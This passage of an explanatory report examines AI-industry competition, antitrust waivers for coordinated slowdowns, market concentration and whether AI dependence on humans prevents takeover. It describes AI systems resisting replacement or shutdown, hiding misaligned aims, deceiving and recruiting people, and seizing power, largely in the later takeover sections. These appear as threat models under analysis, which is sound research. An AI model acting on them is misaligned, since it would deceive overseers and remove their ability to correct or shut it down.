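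In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can slow down together without a contract because each adjusts its speed to what it sees the other doing. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat such tacit coordination as an antitrust violation by itself. Companies might therefore be able to pace themselves lawfully by publishing their progress and watching one another. Openness makes this easier, but exchanging confidential details about unreleased models could create a separate antitrust problem, so companies would need to design their disclosures carefully.

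Companies cannot remove the legal risk just by persuading federal officials not to act, because states and private plaintiffs can also sue. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports that such a lawsuit was filed within ten days of Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs claim that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Chief executives who publicly support the same slowdown may therefore face a lawsuit even if they have not agreed on anything.

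### Proposed exemptions

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests building on existing laws. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual harm rather than triple that amount. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could amend it to allow temporary, reviewable pauses in response to specific dangers.

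Another law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, lets companies share information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. Felstead proposes a similar exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier models. Without new legislation, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could update the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Companies can also ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan in advance.

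Several current and former officials doubt that safety cooperation needs an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, invited developers to bring their concerns to him. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google.

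These remarks mostly concern shared safety work, which is easier to defend than an agreement on speed. Officials have a precedent for such work in a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to exchange technical information about cyber threats. As Mondaq notes, that statement does not necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. A developer could therefore be allowed to warn its rivals about a dangerous flaw but not to agree with them on how long they should all pause to fix it.

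The two sides also describe the request differently. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver", but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. As late as November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law was enough or a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

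### The objection that pacing protects incumbents

Opponents suspect that the leading developers want an antitrust waiver to limit competition as well as to prevent catastrophe. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted barriers to entry, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies with aligned commercial interests should not write the rules under the protection of a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Some lawmakers also worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

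Fudenberg and Koh's model can be used to show when this suspicion would be justified. They assume that both firms' profits rise when they advance together, so the firms give up profit by slowing down and do it only to avoid a disaster. But price competition might pass most of the benefits of progress on to customers. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a rival's progress at full speed lowers a firm's profits by 50% a year instead of 20%. Profits then shrink by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace. The firms would want to slow down even if AI posed no danger, and customers would wait longer for better models without becoming any safer.

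The sharp fall in AI prices described earlier makes this a realistic possibility, although the developers could still be right about the danger. Since a slowdown could be both profitable and prudent, a company's support for one is not strong evidence of its motives. A slowdown among today's leaders would achieve little if another company could soon overtake them, so the leaders have a safety reason to want rules that also bind newcomers, but those rules could also make it harder for newcomers to compete.

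The terms of an agreement to slow down would be better evidence of the companies' motives than its supporters' statements. Companies that mainly wanted to reduce danger should be willing to accept a pause that begins only after a failed safety test and ends when an independent evaluator confirms the problem is fixed. They would also have no need to discuss prices or customers. A cartel would prefer a slowdown with no fixed end, on conditions its members could set.

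## The case that concentration creates dangers of its own

Critics of an antitrust waiver worry mostly that it would harm customers and smaller competitors, but an industry with few developers could also be less safe, even if each of them spent more on safeguards. More hospitals, banks and governments would depend on the same models, fewer outsiders could check developers' claims about those models, and whoever controlled the leading model might gain power over everybody else. Some researchers who worry about an AI race therefore oppose ending it by creating a single developer.

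### When many users rely on one model

A few models already support applications in health care, finance, education and other fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, warns that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. A government order can have a similar effect. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, writes that the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model, because of a domestic cybersecurity concern. Allied countries also lost access, which officials had not seriously considered.

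Whether more models would help depends on the type of failure. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of developing a serious flaw in a given year. If everybody uses one model, there is a 5% chance that a flaw affects everybody. If five models with unrelated flaws each serve a fifth of users, the chance that they all fail is about 1 in 3 million, but the chance that at least one fails rises to 23%. Spreading users over several models is worthwhile if losing every hospital's system at once would be much worse than losing a fifth of them on five occasions. But if a single escaped system could cause a global catastrophe, fewer models would be safer, because each additional model raises the chance of at least one failure.

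Separately developed models may also share vulnerabilities, because they seem to process information in similar ways, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If half of each model's 5% risk came from a flaw common to all five, the chance that they all fail would be about 2.5%. The 2025 edition of the report found little research on predicting or preventing single points of failure, so the figure of half is a guess.

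In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) fears that the American industry will become a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers make nearly identical systems with the same blind spots. He already sees signs of this in the years that six well-funded companies have spent building ever-larger language models. More companies would make users safer only if they built their systems differently.

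### Fewer methods and fewer outside checks

If five teams try different ways of making AI systems safe and each has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. A merged developer could fund all five approaches, but its managers would have to keep paying for work they thought unpromising. The drawback of separate teams is that a successful method protects everybody only if its inventors share it. Competition may encourage sharing. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, suggests that developers may publish safety work to look more responsible than their competitors.

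A monopolist has less reason to release what it finds. Corrigan gives the example of Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. AT&T's monopoly profits paid for basic research that led to lasers and solar cells. But the company kept the answering machine and the speakerphone off the market because it feared they would hurt its business. In 1956, an antitrust settlement forced it to license more than 7,800 patents, and follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%. A dominant AI developer might likewise fund long-term safety research that a struggling competitor would cut, but withhold a test result that made its main product look dangerous.

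Competitors are also among the few outsiders with the skill and the motive to expose a developer's misconduct. If a company claims its model does not deceive testers, a rival that trains similar models can judge whether the test was sound. Regulators can also give several developers' models the same test and ask why one did worse.

The usual reply is that a few developers are easier to monitor. With thirty skilled inspectors, a regulator could assign ten to each of three developers, but only two to each of fifteen. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, suggests that the evaluators whom the White House Accord places inside AI companies could also check how much computing power each company uses to serve customers. That would be hard to arrange for dozens of companies. But monitoring is a better argument for reducing fifteen developers to three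 than three to one, because inspectors would have no other developer to compare the last one with.

### How a dominant developer could shape its own rules

Suppose a safety rule would cost the industry 100, and the industry could defeat it with a lobbying campaign costing 30. A monopolist would pay for the campaign. If five equal firms shared the cost of the rule, each would save only 20 by defeating it, so none would pay for the campaign alone, although they could pool their money through a trade association.

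A dominant developer would also have knowledge that regulators needed and could not easily get elsewhere. If hospitals and ministries relied on its model, officials could not order a shutdown without harming those institutions too. The government would therefore find its strongest sanction hardest to use against the company whose failure would do the most damage.

A developer may also welcome rules that keep competitors out, as critics of the antitrust waiver suspect. In the newspaper column *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI Is Not the New 'Manhattan Project'"), Tooze notes that warnings of existential risk from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic immediately raised the same suspicion. Townhall, which supports the White House Accord, says the accord was "shaped with industry input". Regulators need such input to understand how the technology works, so it does not prove capture,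 but companies that write the tests can choose ones they already pass.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want new policies to avoid disadvantaging more cautious developers. They also oppose creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. Their recommendations include making AI research more visible to the public and increasing the government's own expertise, which would make officials less dependent on what the companies tell them.

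Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers a more extreme form of capture. In this scenario, governments that badly want economic growth and fear foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to take over much of the economy, including energy and logistics, and then become partners of the security services. Eventually they can pressure a whole country by denying it access to essential applications. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and it depends on advanced AI continuing to require a great deal of capital and private knowledge.

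### What a long lead makes possible

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead lets the leading team take more precautions. But a developer that is far ahead of everybody else may also be able to seize power.

People who try to take over a country normally need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help. Carvalho argues that capable AI systems and robots would let a small group rule without much cooperation, because production and military strength would no longer require a large population. Forethought adds that a developer without close rivals can keep its best system for itself, whereas a competing developer has to sell access to keep up. The people in charge could also train the system to be secretly loyal to them, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to discover it.

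Such a coup could also end with nobody in control of the AI. *AI-enabled coups* warns that a small group could use AI to seize power, and one commenter discussing it points out that the plotters would have to trust the systems they used. They could not easily ask other people to supervise those systems during the attempt, so a misaligned system would have a good opportunity to take power for itself.

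Even without a coup, losing control of the leading system would be more dangerous if no other system were nearly as capable. Defenders would need to find its copies, repair the software it had broken into and predict what it would do next. A rival's system might help them if it were a few months behind, but might be useless if it were two years behind. Even a close rival's system might not help, because it might have the same flaw or cooperate with the escaped one.

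Forethought suggests ways to keep the leader's advantage small. A government could make the leading developer offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best one. It could also make the developer sell other AI projects the parameters of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best. These measures would weaken the leader's hold on power but also shorten the lead that allows it to slow down.

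Rapid imitation has its own dangers. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post about an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, argues that competitors and eventually open models will probably match those abilities. A smaller group could then disrupt important digital infrastructure at a critical moment. Although disrupting a government is much easier than replacing one, and defenders would have the same tools, a coup could begin with such disruption.

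### Whether some market power is desirable

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that any developer can stay far ahead. They accept that only about four companies work at the frontier, but argue that followers can produce an equally good model about six months later for a fraction of the cost. OpenAI said it spent more than $100 million training GPT-4. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a much better model and reported a training cost of just over $5 million, although critics objected that this left out the cost of earlier research. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, somebody could match a $1 billion model for about $125 million two years later.

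Goldstein and Salib also argue that an industry can innovate quickly with only a few firms. A firm facing many imitators may never earn back what it spent on innovation, while a firm without rivals has little reason to improve. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt found that innovation is greatest between these extremes. Goldstein and Salib think that today's AI industry might be close to this point, because the leaders can briefly earn high profits before followers catch up. If so, the best response to the leaders' market power might be to do nothing for now.

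Goldstein and Salib's argument is about prices, quality and innovation. They do not claim that concentration makes AI safer. They are "very sympathetic" to concerns about existential risk, but consider them "orthogonal to the question of market power" and leave them aside. They say governments should regulate serious dangers, including AI-assisted biological weapons and systems whose goals people can't control, but they object to using antimonopoly rules for this purpose.

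In the race models, the two questions are connected, because the number of developers affects how fast they go or how much care they take. Faster innovation could also bring dangerous capabilities sooner. The evidence on followers is more useful for the safety debate, since a leader that rivals match within six months has less time to exploit its position. But this evidence comes from released models, and a developer's best model may still be private. Six months might also be enough time for a developer to exploit its lead if its AI had begun to speed up the developer's own research.

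### One Western project

The United States could create a monopoly deliberately. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* reports that in 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a program like the Manhattan Project for advanced AI. According to SoylentNews, Sam Altman has also wondered whether it might be better to build AGI as a government project, though he thought nationalisation unlikely.

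A single project would end the race between Western companies, but Forethought expects this to help less than it might seem, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulation could slow separate companies anyway. The effect on the race with China is even less clear. Combining the companies' computing power could lengthen the American lead, which would give the project more time to slow down later. But bureaucracy could hold the project back, and China might combine its own resources in response.

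For example, if the United States is 36 months from AGI and China is 48, the lead is 12 months. If a single project cut the American time by a quarter, to 27 months, the lead would grow to 21 months. But if China then cut its time by a quarter too, to 36 months, the lead would shrink to nine months. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to use its lead to pause.

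A single project would have fewer systems to protect from theft and could rely on government security. It would also be a more valuable target, so attackers would probably try harder and start earlier. If thieves had an independent 10% chance of stealing a model from each of three companies, the chance of at least one theft would be about 27%. Merging the companies would make theft less likely unless attackers' extra effort raised the single project's risk above that level. Forethought thinks centralising development would do more to keep models away from smaller groups than from China, which would have the resources and a stronger motive to steal them.

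A single project would more clearly centralise power, because it would have more resources than any company today, less reason to sell its best systems, and closer ties to the government. Some of this centralisation can happen without a merger. In October 2026, President Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Il Giornale's *Trump, mossa strategica* says that this concentrates decisions in the executive and, for the moment, leaves out Congress.

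Forethought concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. The conclusion depends partly on an estimate that the chance of doom from misalignment is below 10%. Suppose a single project cut that chance by a fifth but raised the chance of an equally bad seizure of power by three percentage points. If the chance of doom started at 10%, the project would remove two percentage points of risk and add three, whereas at 50% it would remove ten while still adding three. Anyone who accepted the 75% in Gan's calibrated race would have a much stronger reason to centralise.

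### An international project

Several governments could share control of a single developer. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a note in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up to run communications satellites. Members would ban large training runs outside the project unless it approved them. With a temporary monopoly, the project could slow down at the most dangerous stage. Even a pause of a few months could be very valuable, according to the note.

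The United States and eight allies would found the project, and other countries could join later. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, every founder could shut down the data centres, and each would hold only part of the encrypted model. The United States could therefore block a release, but it could not authorise one or run the model alone without breaking the agreement.

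The plan relies on countries keeping their promises when one of them may be about to gain enormous power. If American officials controlled the contractor and half of the data centres, their partners might not be able to enforce a vote against them. The author tentatively favours an international project, but has grown more hesitant since writing the note, partly because they now think ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment, which would make a monopoly less necessary.

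### Supervised and unsupervised monopolies

A single developer could be an accountable public body or a company that answers to one person, and several developers could work under strict rules or almost none. Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters much more than whether there is one project or several. A well-designed single project might only train and test the main models, leaving private companies to adapt them and compete to sell access.

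Having more companies does not guarantee that more people share in important decisions. War on the Rocks compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who can order a nuclear attack alone, because each company head can release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. Three chief executives who each decide alone could be less accountable than one project whose board, safety officials and outside evaluators must all agree to a release.

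Supervision can also change whether a monopolist builds ordinary safeguards. In the first section's example, a firm left out a safeguard that cost 5 because it would have saved the firm only 3.2. If an inspector had a 50% chance of catching the omission and could impose a fine of 6, leaving the safeguard out would cost an extra 3 on average, so the firm would build it. The same fine would work for both firms in the two-firm example, since each gained only 1.8 by leaving the safeguard out.

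Competition makes it harder for a developer to escape this kind of control. Forethought points out that checks on a single project would be policies that its leaders could try to reverse, whereas a competing company also has to satisfy customers who can leave. If a monopolist used its political influence to cut the chance of a fine from 50% to 25%, the expected fine would fall to 1.5, and the monopolist would once again save money by leaving out the safeguard.

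## Whether dependence on human labour and infrastructure restrains AI systems

Suppose a developer leaves out a safeguard because of competition or a lack of supervision, and a misaligned system escapes. Some writers think the system's physical dependence on people would keep it from attacking humanity, or would at least leave people able to stop it. If they are right, the harm from missing safeguards is limited, and it matters less how many developers there are or how much each spends on safety.

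### The argument for restraint

AI systems run on chips, and chips need power. People run the power stations, replace broken parts and make new chips, so a system that killed or disabled them would soon stop working. A capable system with long-term aims would foresee this and avoid harming people, because it could not pursue those aims after it had stopped. As long as it needed people, they could also stop it by refusing to work or cutting off its power.

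A post by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI might develop, applies this argument to an extreme takeover scenario. In 2022, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI could look like everybody on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts replies that the AI could also lose such a conflict, because the power grid would fail with nobody to run or repair it. GPUs last only about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. A few companies in different countries control each step, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the minds of experienced engineers.

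Electricity would run out long before GPUs did. If a sixth of the remaining GPUs failed each year and nobody replaced them, 40% would still work after five years, but they would be useless without electricity.

A very intelligent AI might work out how to do all these jobs itself. AI Impacts answers that the AI would be risking its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as a person's would not solve the problem, because people still need years to learn a trade. The AI could practise first, but people would notice it running its own chip factory much more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims.

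The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues more broadly in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. When he wrote, few if any robots could repair an overhead power line or replace a failing server. People who fear superior intelligence sometimes point to the European conquest of the Americas. One answer in the discussion of Lee's essay is that the Europeans were no more intelligent than the people they conquered. On this view, their main advantage apart from the diseases they carried was the weapons they brought, which they would have needed decades to make from scratch.

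Replying to readers of another Understanding AI article, Lee adds that an AI might design a rocket quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it. Every simulation leaves something out, and only a physical test shows whether the omission matters. A reader objected that engineers can build a new skyscraper without first seeing several collapse, because they have data from earlier buildings. An AI could likewise need fewer tests than people do. But nobody has data on chip factories or power grids that run without people, so an AI would have less evidence to use there.

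People use AI systems' dependence on human labour and infrastructure to argue that these systems won't wipe out humanity, won't take control of it, and won't do serious harm. The evidence for these three claims differs greatly.

### Whether an AI system could wipe out humanity

Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND studied how an AI might cause human extinction. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for counterexamples. Vermeer summarises the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American.

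An AI that launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, because people are widely dispersed and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and one that killed 99.9999% would leave about 8,000. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everybody it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find them.

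Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But much stronger greenhouse gases exist. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

The RAND researchers concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim at it, control the key physical systems, such as missiles or chemical plants, persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without people once society began to collapse. Vermeer considers it plausible that somebody could create an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

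These four requirements may give less protection than they appear to. Suppose an advanced AI had a 30% chance of meeting each one. If the chances were independent, it would have less than a 1% chance of meeting all four. But greater intelligence would help with control, persuasion and self-reliance, so the combined chance could be much closer to 30%.

The methods could also reinforce one another. According to a passage from RAND's 2025 report quoted by the technology site The Sociable, a pathogen might not have to be more than 99% lethal if the attacker also launched nuclear weapons at surviving population centres. A system more intelligent than the researchers might find a method they did not consider.

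RAND's conclusion nevertheless fills a gap in the AI Impacts argument, which applies only to systems with long-term aims. AI Impacts accepts that a system without such aims might have no reason to preserve itself, but replies that it would also have less reason to gather resources or kill anybody. Still, AI Impacts does not dismiss the possibility that an AI could kill others and then itself, as some people do. A system could also destroy itself by mistake, for instance by overestimating how well its robots could run a power station.

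Dependence on human labour and infrastructure would still make it hard for such a system to kill everyone. If the grid failed soon after the first attack, the system would stop working before it found the last survivors. Greenhouse gases are a partial exception, because they would stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years after the system had stopped. But the system would have to produce them while society still functioned, and conceal chemical production on an enormous scale.

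Dependence on humans gives a system with long-term aims a reason to delay an attack, but it may not wait until that dependence ends. Suppose it expects a 5% chance of surviving if it attacks today, and a 60% chance of both escaping notice and surviving the attack if it waits until robots can do all the work it needs. It would wait. But if it learned that its developer was about to replace it, its chance of success from waiting might fall to 2%, and an immediate attack would become the better gamble.

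### Whether a few machines could start again

The claim that an AI would soon stop without people assumes that it needs something like today's industry, but it might need much less. In one hypothetical case, everybody dies at once and one AI survives. It is as able as a brilliant scientist, can run on a single chip, and has a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. It could collect chips from abandoned houses and data centres, take more solar panels from roofs, and run another copy of itself on each working set. The robots could build other robots from scavenged parts. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and GPUs that the AI kept cool and clean might last for decades, much longer than the lifetime AI Impacts gives.

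Eventually the AI would need new chips. The supply chain for the most advanced chips today is complicated partly because manufacturers have spent decades cutting costs. They print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which requires very complex machines but is fast enough to be profitable. Electron beams can draw finer details with much simpler machines, but far too slowly for mass production. An AI without customers or competitors could accept that slower pace and run warehouses full of electron-beam machines.

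Sceptics answer that the power grid would fail within days and the generators within weeks, long before any robot could make a chip. This objection is strong if the AI needs a large data centre, but weak if it has its own solar panels. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but a good electrical engineer could get one working again with car batteries and common parts. An AI with equal skill and good enough robots could presumably do the same. If all this is right, the AI could rebuild, though perhaps very slowly.

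It is doubtful whether robots would last long enough to replace themselves. If a pair of robots could build another pair in three months and worked for two years before wearing out, one pair would become about a thousand pairs in two and a half years. If each pair wore out after two months, the first would fail before it had finished its replacement. The example also assumes that a very capable AI can run on one chip, whereas today's frontier models need several linked chips and a dependable power supply.

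An AI able to start again might still prefer not to, because AI Impacts' point about gambling on untested skills applies here too. How long it would face that gamble is uncertain. A reader of the AI Impacts post agreed that a hostile AI would need people for at least some time, but complained that the post overlooked obvious ways to shorten that time. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI will stop needing people, though Cotra, who works at METR, says that full extinction seems to require AI that can sustain itself without human labour.

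Dependence on human labour and infrastructure makes extinction less likely for now. It gives an AI system that aims to survive a reason not to kill everyone, and it makes killing everyone harder for a system without that aim. The exceptions are systems with very capable robots or a weapon that keeps killing on its own.

### Whether people would stay in control

A conqueror who needs people's labour has a reason to keep them alive, but not to leave them free. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered within a day. The threat of further bombing was believable because a German army was already in the country, so an AI would need some comparable means of force to make such a threat. If an AI had been in Germany's position, its need for Dutch farmers and engineers would not have protected the Dutch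 government.

The people a ruler depends on also find it hard to use their power. Any government would fall if all its electricians and farmers stopped work together, but each of them normally has a reason to keep working and may not know whether the others would join a strike.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes in his blog Cold Takes how AI systems without bodies could gain the means to overpower people. He assumes an AI that can do any job a person could do remotely. He uses a forecast that training it would take 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population.

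One reader objected that a developer might have no money left to run so many copies of its AI system. Karnofsky answered that investors who had risked a large sum on a speculative project would invest at least as much again once it had worked.

In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs earn money by trading and by developing new technology. They recruit people with payments, deception, threats or promises of good treatment later. These recruits rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the authorities see only ordinary businesses. The AIs could also take over a company's servers while faking evidence that they were doing the company's work. Once they had somewhere to operate safe from shutdown, they could build or steal enough weapons to make people hesitate to attack them.

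Lee finds the last step least believable. He imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and asks how it would build an army. A large factory would need a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Employees would realize they were making killer robots, and some would tell the government. On a remote island, the AI would have to build ports and airports before factories, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make guns but not the heavy equipment that a global war requires.

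This is a good objection to the claim that an AI could build a new army in secret, but an AI may not need one. Karnofsky also considers AIs that already operate military drones or can break into other people's computer systems. In that case, governments would already have built the weapons, with the permits and workers that Lee thinks an AI would struggle to obtain.

An AI would also not have to persuade people to keep the power on. AI Impacts argues that winning over everybody with the necessary skills, scattered around the world, would be much harder than persuading a small group. But power station staff already work for wages and do not know which programs use the electricity, so an AI that paid its bills could rely on the ordinary economy without their active support. One reader of Lee's essay noted that workers in an Amazon warehouse already follow a computer's instructions about what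 to pack, and that an AI controlling Google Maps could redirect large numbers of drivers. Lee could not see how an AI would get from traffic jams and toy drones to taking over the world.

He also doubts that an AI would be good at persuasion, because people trust friends and are easier to persuade face to face, and an AI starts with neither advantage. If a stranger asked many employees of one company oddly specific questions, the company would soon tell them to stop answering. A reader replied that large organisations often fall for fraudulent emails. Lee's objection is also weaker for a widely used chatbot than for an AI that has to contact people unexpectedly, because people who consult a chatbot every day don't see it as a stranger.

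Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover, but not necessarily a prompt response. In civil wars, people often start fighting quickly once they think they can win together, and AIs might do the same. One of his readers thought people would unite against an AI more readily than they do in a civil war, because almost everybody would lose from a takeover.

The AIs would have to cooperate too. Karnofsky concedes that their aims might differ, but thinks that similar training could make the AIs more like one another than like people. Market concentration could increase the chance of cooperation, because millions of copies of one developer's model are more likely to share a hidden aim than models from several independent developers.

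### Control that people give away

An AI would not have to seize weapons or power stations if people had already put it in charge of them. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people will do this willingly. MIRI campaigns for the world to stop before anybody builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in every intellectual ability.

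Companies use the best AI they can afford, and they give it access to anything it can make cheaper or faster. In 2016, for instance, Google used DeepMind's AI to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. A model powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be one of the most useful ever built, so it would probably already be running much of the economy.

Competition would also encourage companies to stop checking what their AI does. In the essay's example, two investment firms have equally good trading AIs. One firm's team tries to understand each recommendation before acting on it, while the other firm follows every recommendation immediately. If the AIs are better than human traders, the firm without checks can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and will earn much more. Frequent disasters would reverse this advantage, but a misaligned AI that wanted to keep its position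 would have a reason to trade well until it no longer needed the firm.

Lee agrees that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposes keeping AI out of weapons and key infrastructure rather than trying to prevent hostile AI from ever existing. One of his readers pointed out that society would then give up much of what AI and robots could do in the physical world.

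Other readers suggested narrower rules. Repair robots could be kept off the internet and supervised by human operators on site, with perhaps ten robots per operator. But an inspector could not easily tell whether a robot was secretly online, so another reader preferred to ban robots with human-level dexterity, which would cost the economy much more. Either rule would have to apply worldwide, because a company or country that broke it would gain an advantage.

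If these rules failed, people could still try to cut the power. The MIRI essay accepts that this is physically possible, but doubts that people would agree to it in time. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered switching off the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected to the lost production and the danger to life, and Americans were invited to dim their lights for one minute instead. A dangerous AI would be a much better reason for a blackout, but people would first have to believe in the danger. The blackout would also have to last longer and could kill people. According to the essay, the New York blackout of 2003 killed up to 90 people and the Texas grid failure of 2021 killed about 700.

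Switching AI off would do more harm as people came to rely on it. In another of the essay's examples, AI raises the number of lives a hospital saves each week from 100 to 200. If 100 hospitals did equally well, a week without AI would lead to 10,000 more deaths. Suppose officials feared an attack that would kill a million people, and a week's shutdown would prevent it. They would expect the shutdown to save lives overall only if they thought the chance of an attack was above 1%, or above 4% if the shutdown had to last four weeks. Experts might well disagree about whether the chance was that high.

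The MIRI essay says little about shutting down one model and keeping the others. The Fable 5 shutdown that Leicht describes suggests that officials will sometimes do this. If the hospitals could switch to a rival's model and keep 90% of the benefit, a week's shutdown would cause 1,000 deaths instead of 10,000, and a 0.1% chance of an attack would be enough to justify it. A model is therefore easier to shut down in a market with several comparable models, unless they share its flaw. But Fable 5 was a commercial service that its developer could withdraw, and a system that had copied itself to servers around the world would be much harder to remove.

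### Whether a valuable system would have a reason to attack

The economist Joshua Gans offers a different reason for optimism, which would hold even if AI systems no longer needed people. He takes the usual fear to be that a superintelligent AI would kill people because it believed they threatened its existence. He argues that people find AI too valuable even to slow its development, so they would have no reason to threaten it, and it would have no need to kill them. The danger would return if the AI stopped being economically valuable.

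An AI system could also have motives other than self-defence. AI Impacts notes that a system with long-term aims may seek to control as many resources as possible. It could come into conflict with people over land or energy even if none of them had threatened it.

People may also value AI in general without valuing each system. The OECD found that leading models are replaced quickly, so a developer soon has a strong reason to retire an old one. Under Gans's condition, that is when the old model would have a motive to attack. Competition makes this happen sooner. A monopolist might keep the same model in use for longer, which would delay the danger but also give people more time to become dependent on that model.

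People might try to shut down even a useful AI system if they discovered that it was misaligned. Such a system would therefore have a reason to hide its aims or to make sure that nobody could shut it down.

Gans and the MIRI essay make much the same observation, that AI is too useful for people to give up, but draw opposite conclusions. If people will never threaten a valuable AI, it has no need to defend itself, but they have also lost their main way of controlling it. If they remain willing to switch it off, it may still have a motive to attack. Optimists therefore cannot rely on people both to leave AI systems alone and to stop them when necessary. Gans seems less worried than most about losing control, and joked about the quality of human rulers when people asked whether he would really accept being ruled by an AI.

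### Harm that dependence does not prevent

Physical dependence offers much less protection against attacks that fall short of extinction or takeover, because a system can do a great deal of damage while it still relies on people to run the power grid. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on human-run power and hardware throughout. RAND's nuclear scenario would be one of the worst events in history even though people would survive it.

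A system with long-term aims would have some reason to avoid damaging the power stations and chip factories it used, but no such reason to spare a bank, a hospital or a political opponent, unless the damage spread to that infrastructure or provoked people into shutting the system down.

An AI system that depends on human labour has a practical reason to keep the workers it needs alive, but not necessarily anybody else. Lee guesses that a society in which AI directed human workers through cameras and earpieces would take tens of millions of people to sustain. Fifty million would be about 0.6% of the world's population.

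Cutting off an AI system's power or hardware can limit the damage from an attack only if people notice the attack and know where the system is running. This requires monitoring and containment, and developers have to pay for both. The system's physical dependence makes these safeguards more effective but cannot replace them.

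## What AI developers have done about safety while competing

Developers rarely publish what they spend on monitoring and containment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is an exception, and estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The companies' safety policies and their reactions to accidents offer further evidence. In 2026, developers weakened some commitments because of rivals, but they also paused work at considerable cost without waiting for rivals to do the same.

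### What developers disclose about spending and staff

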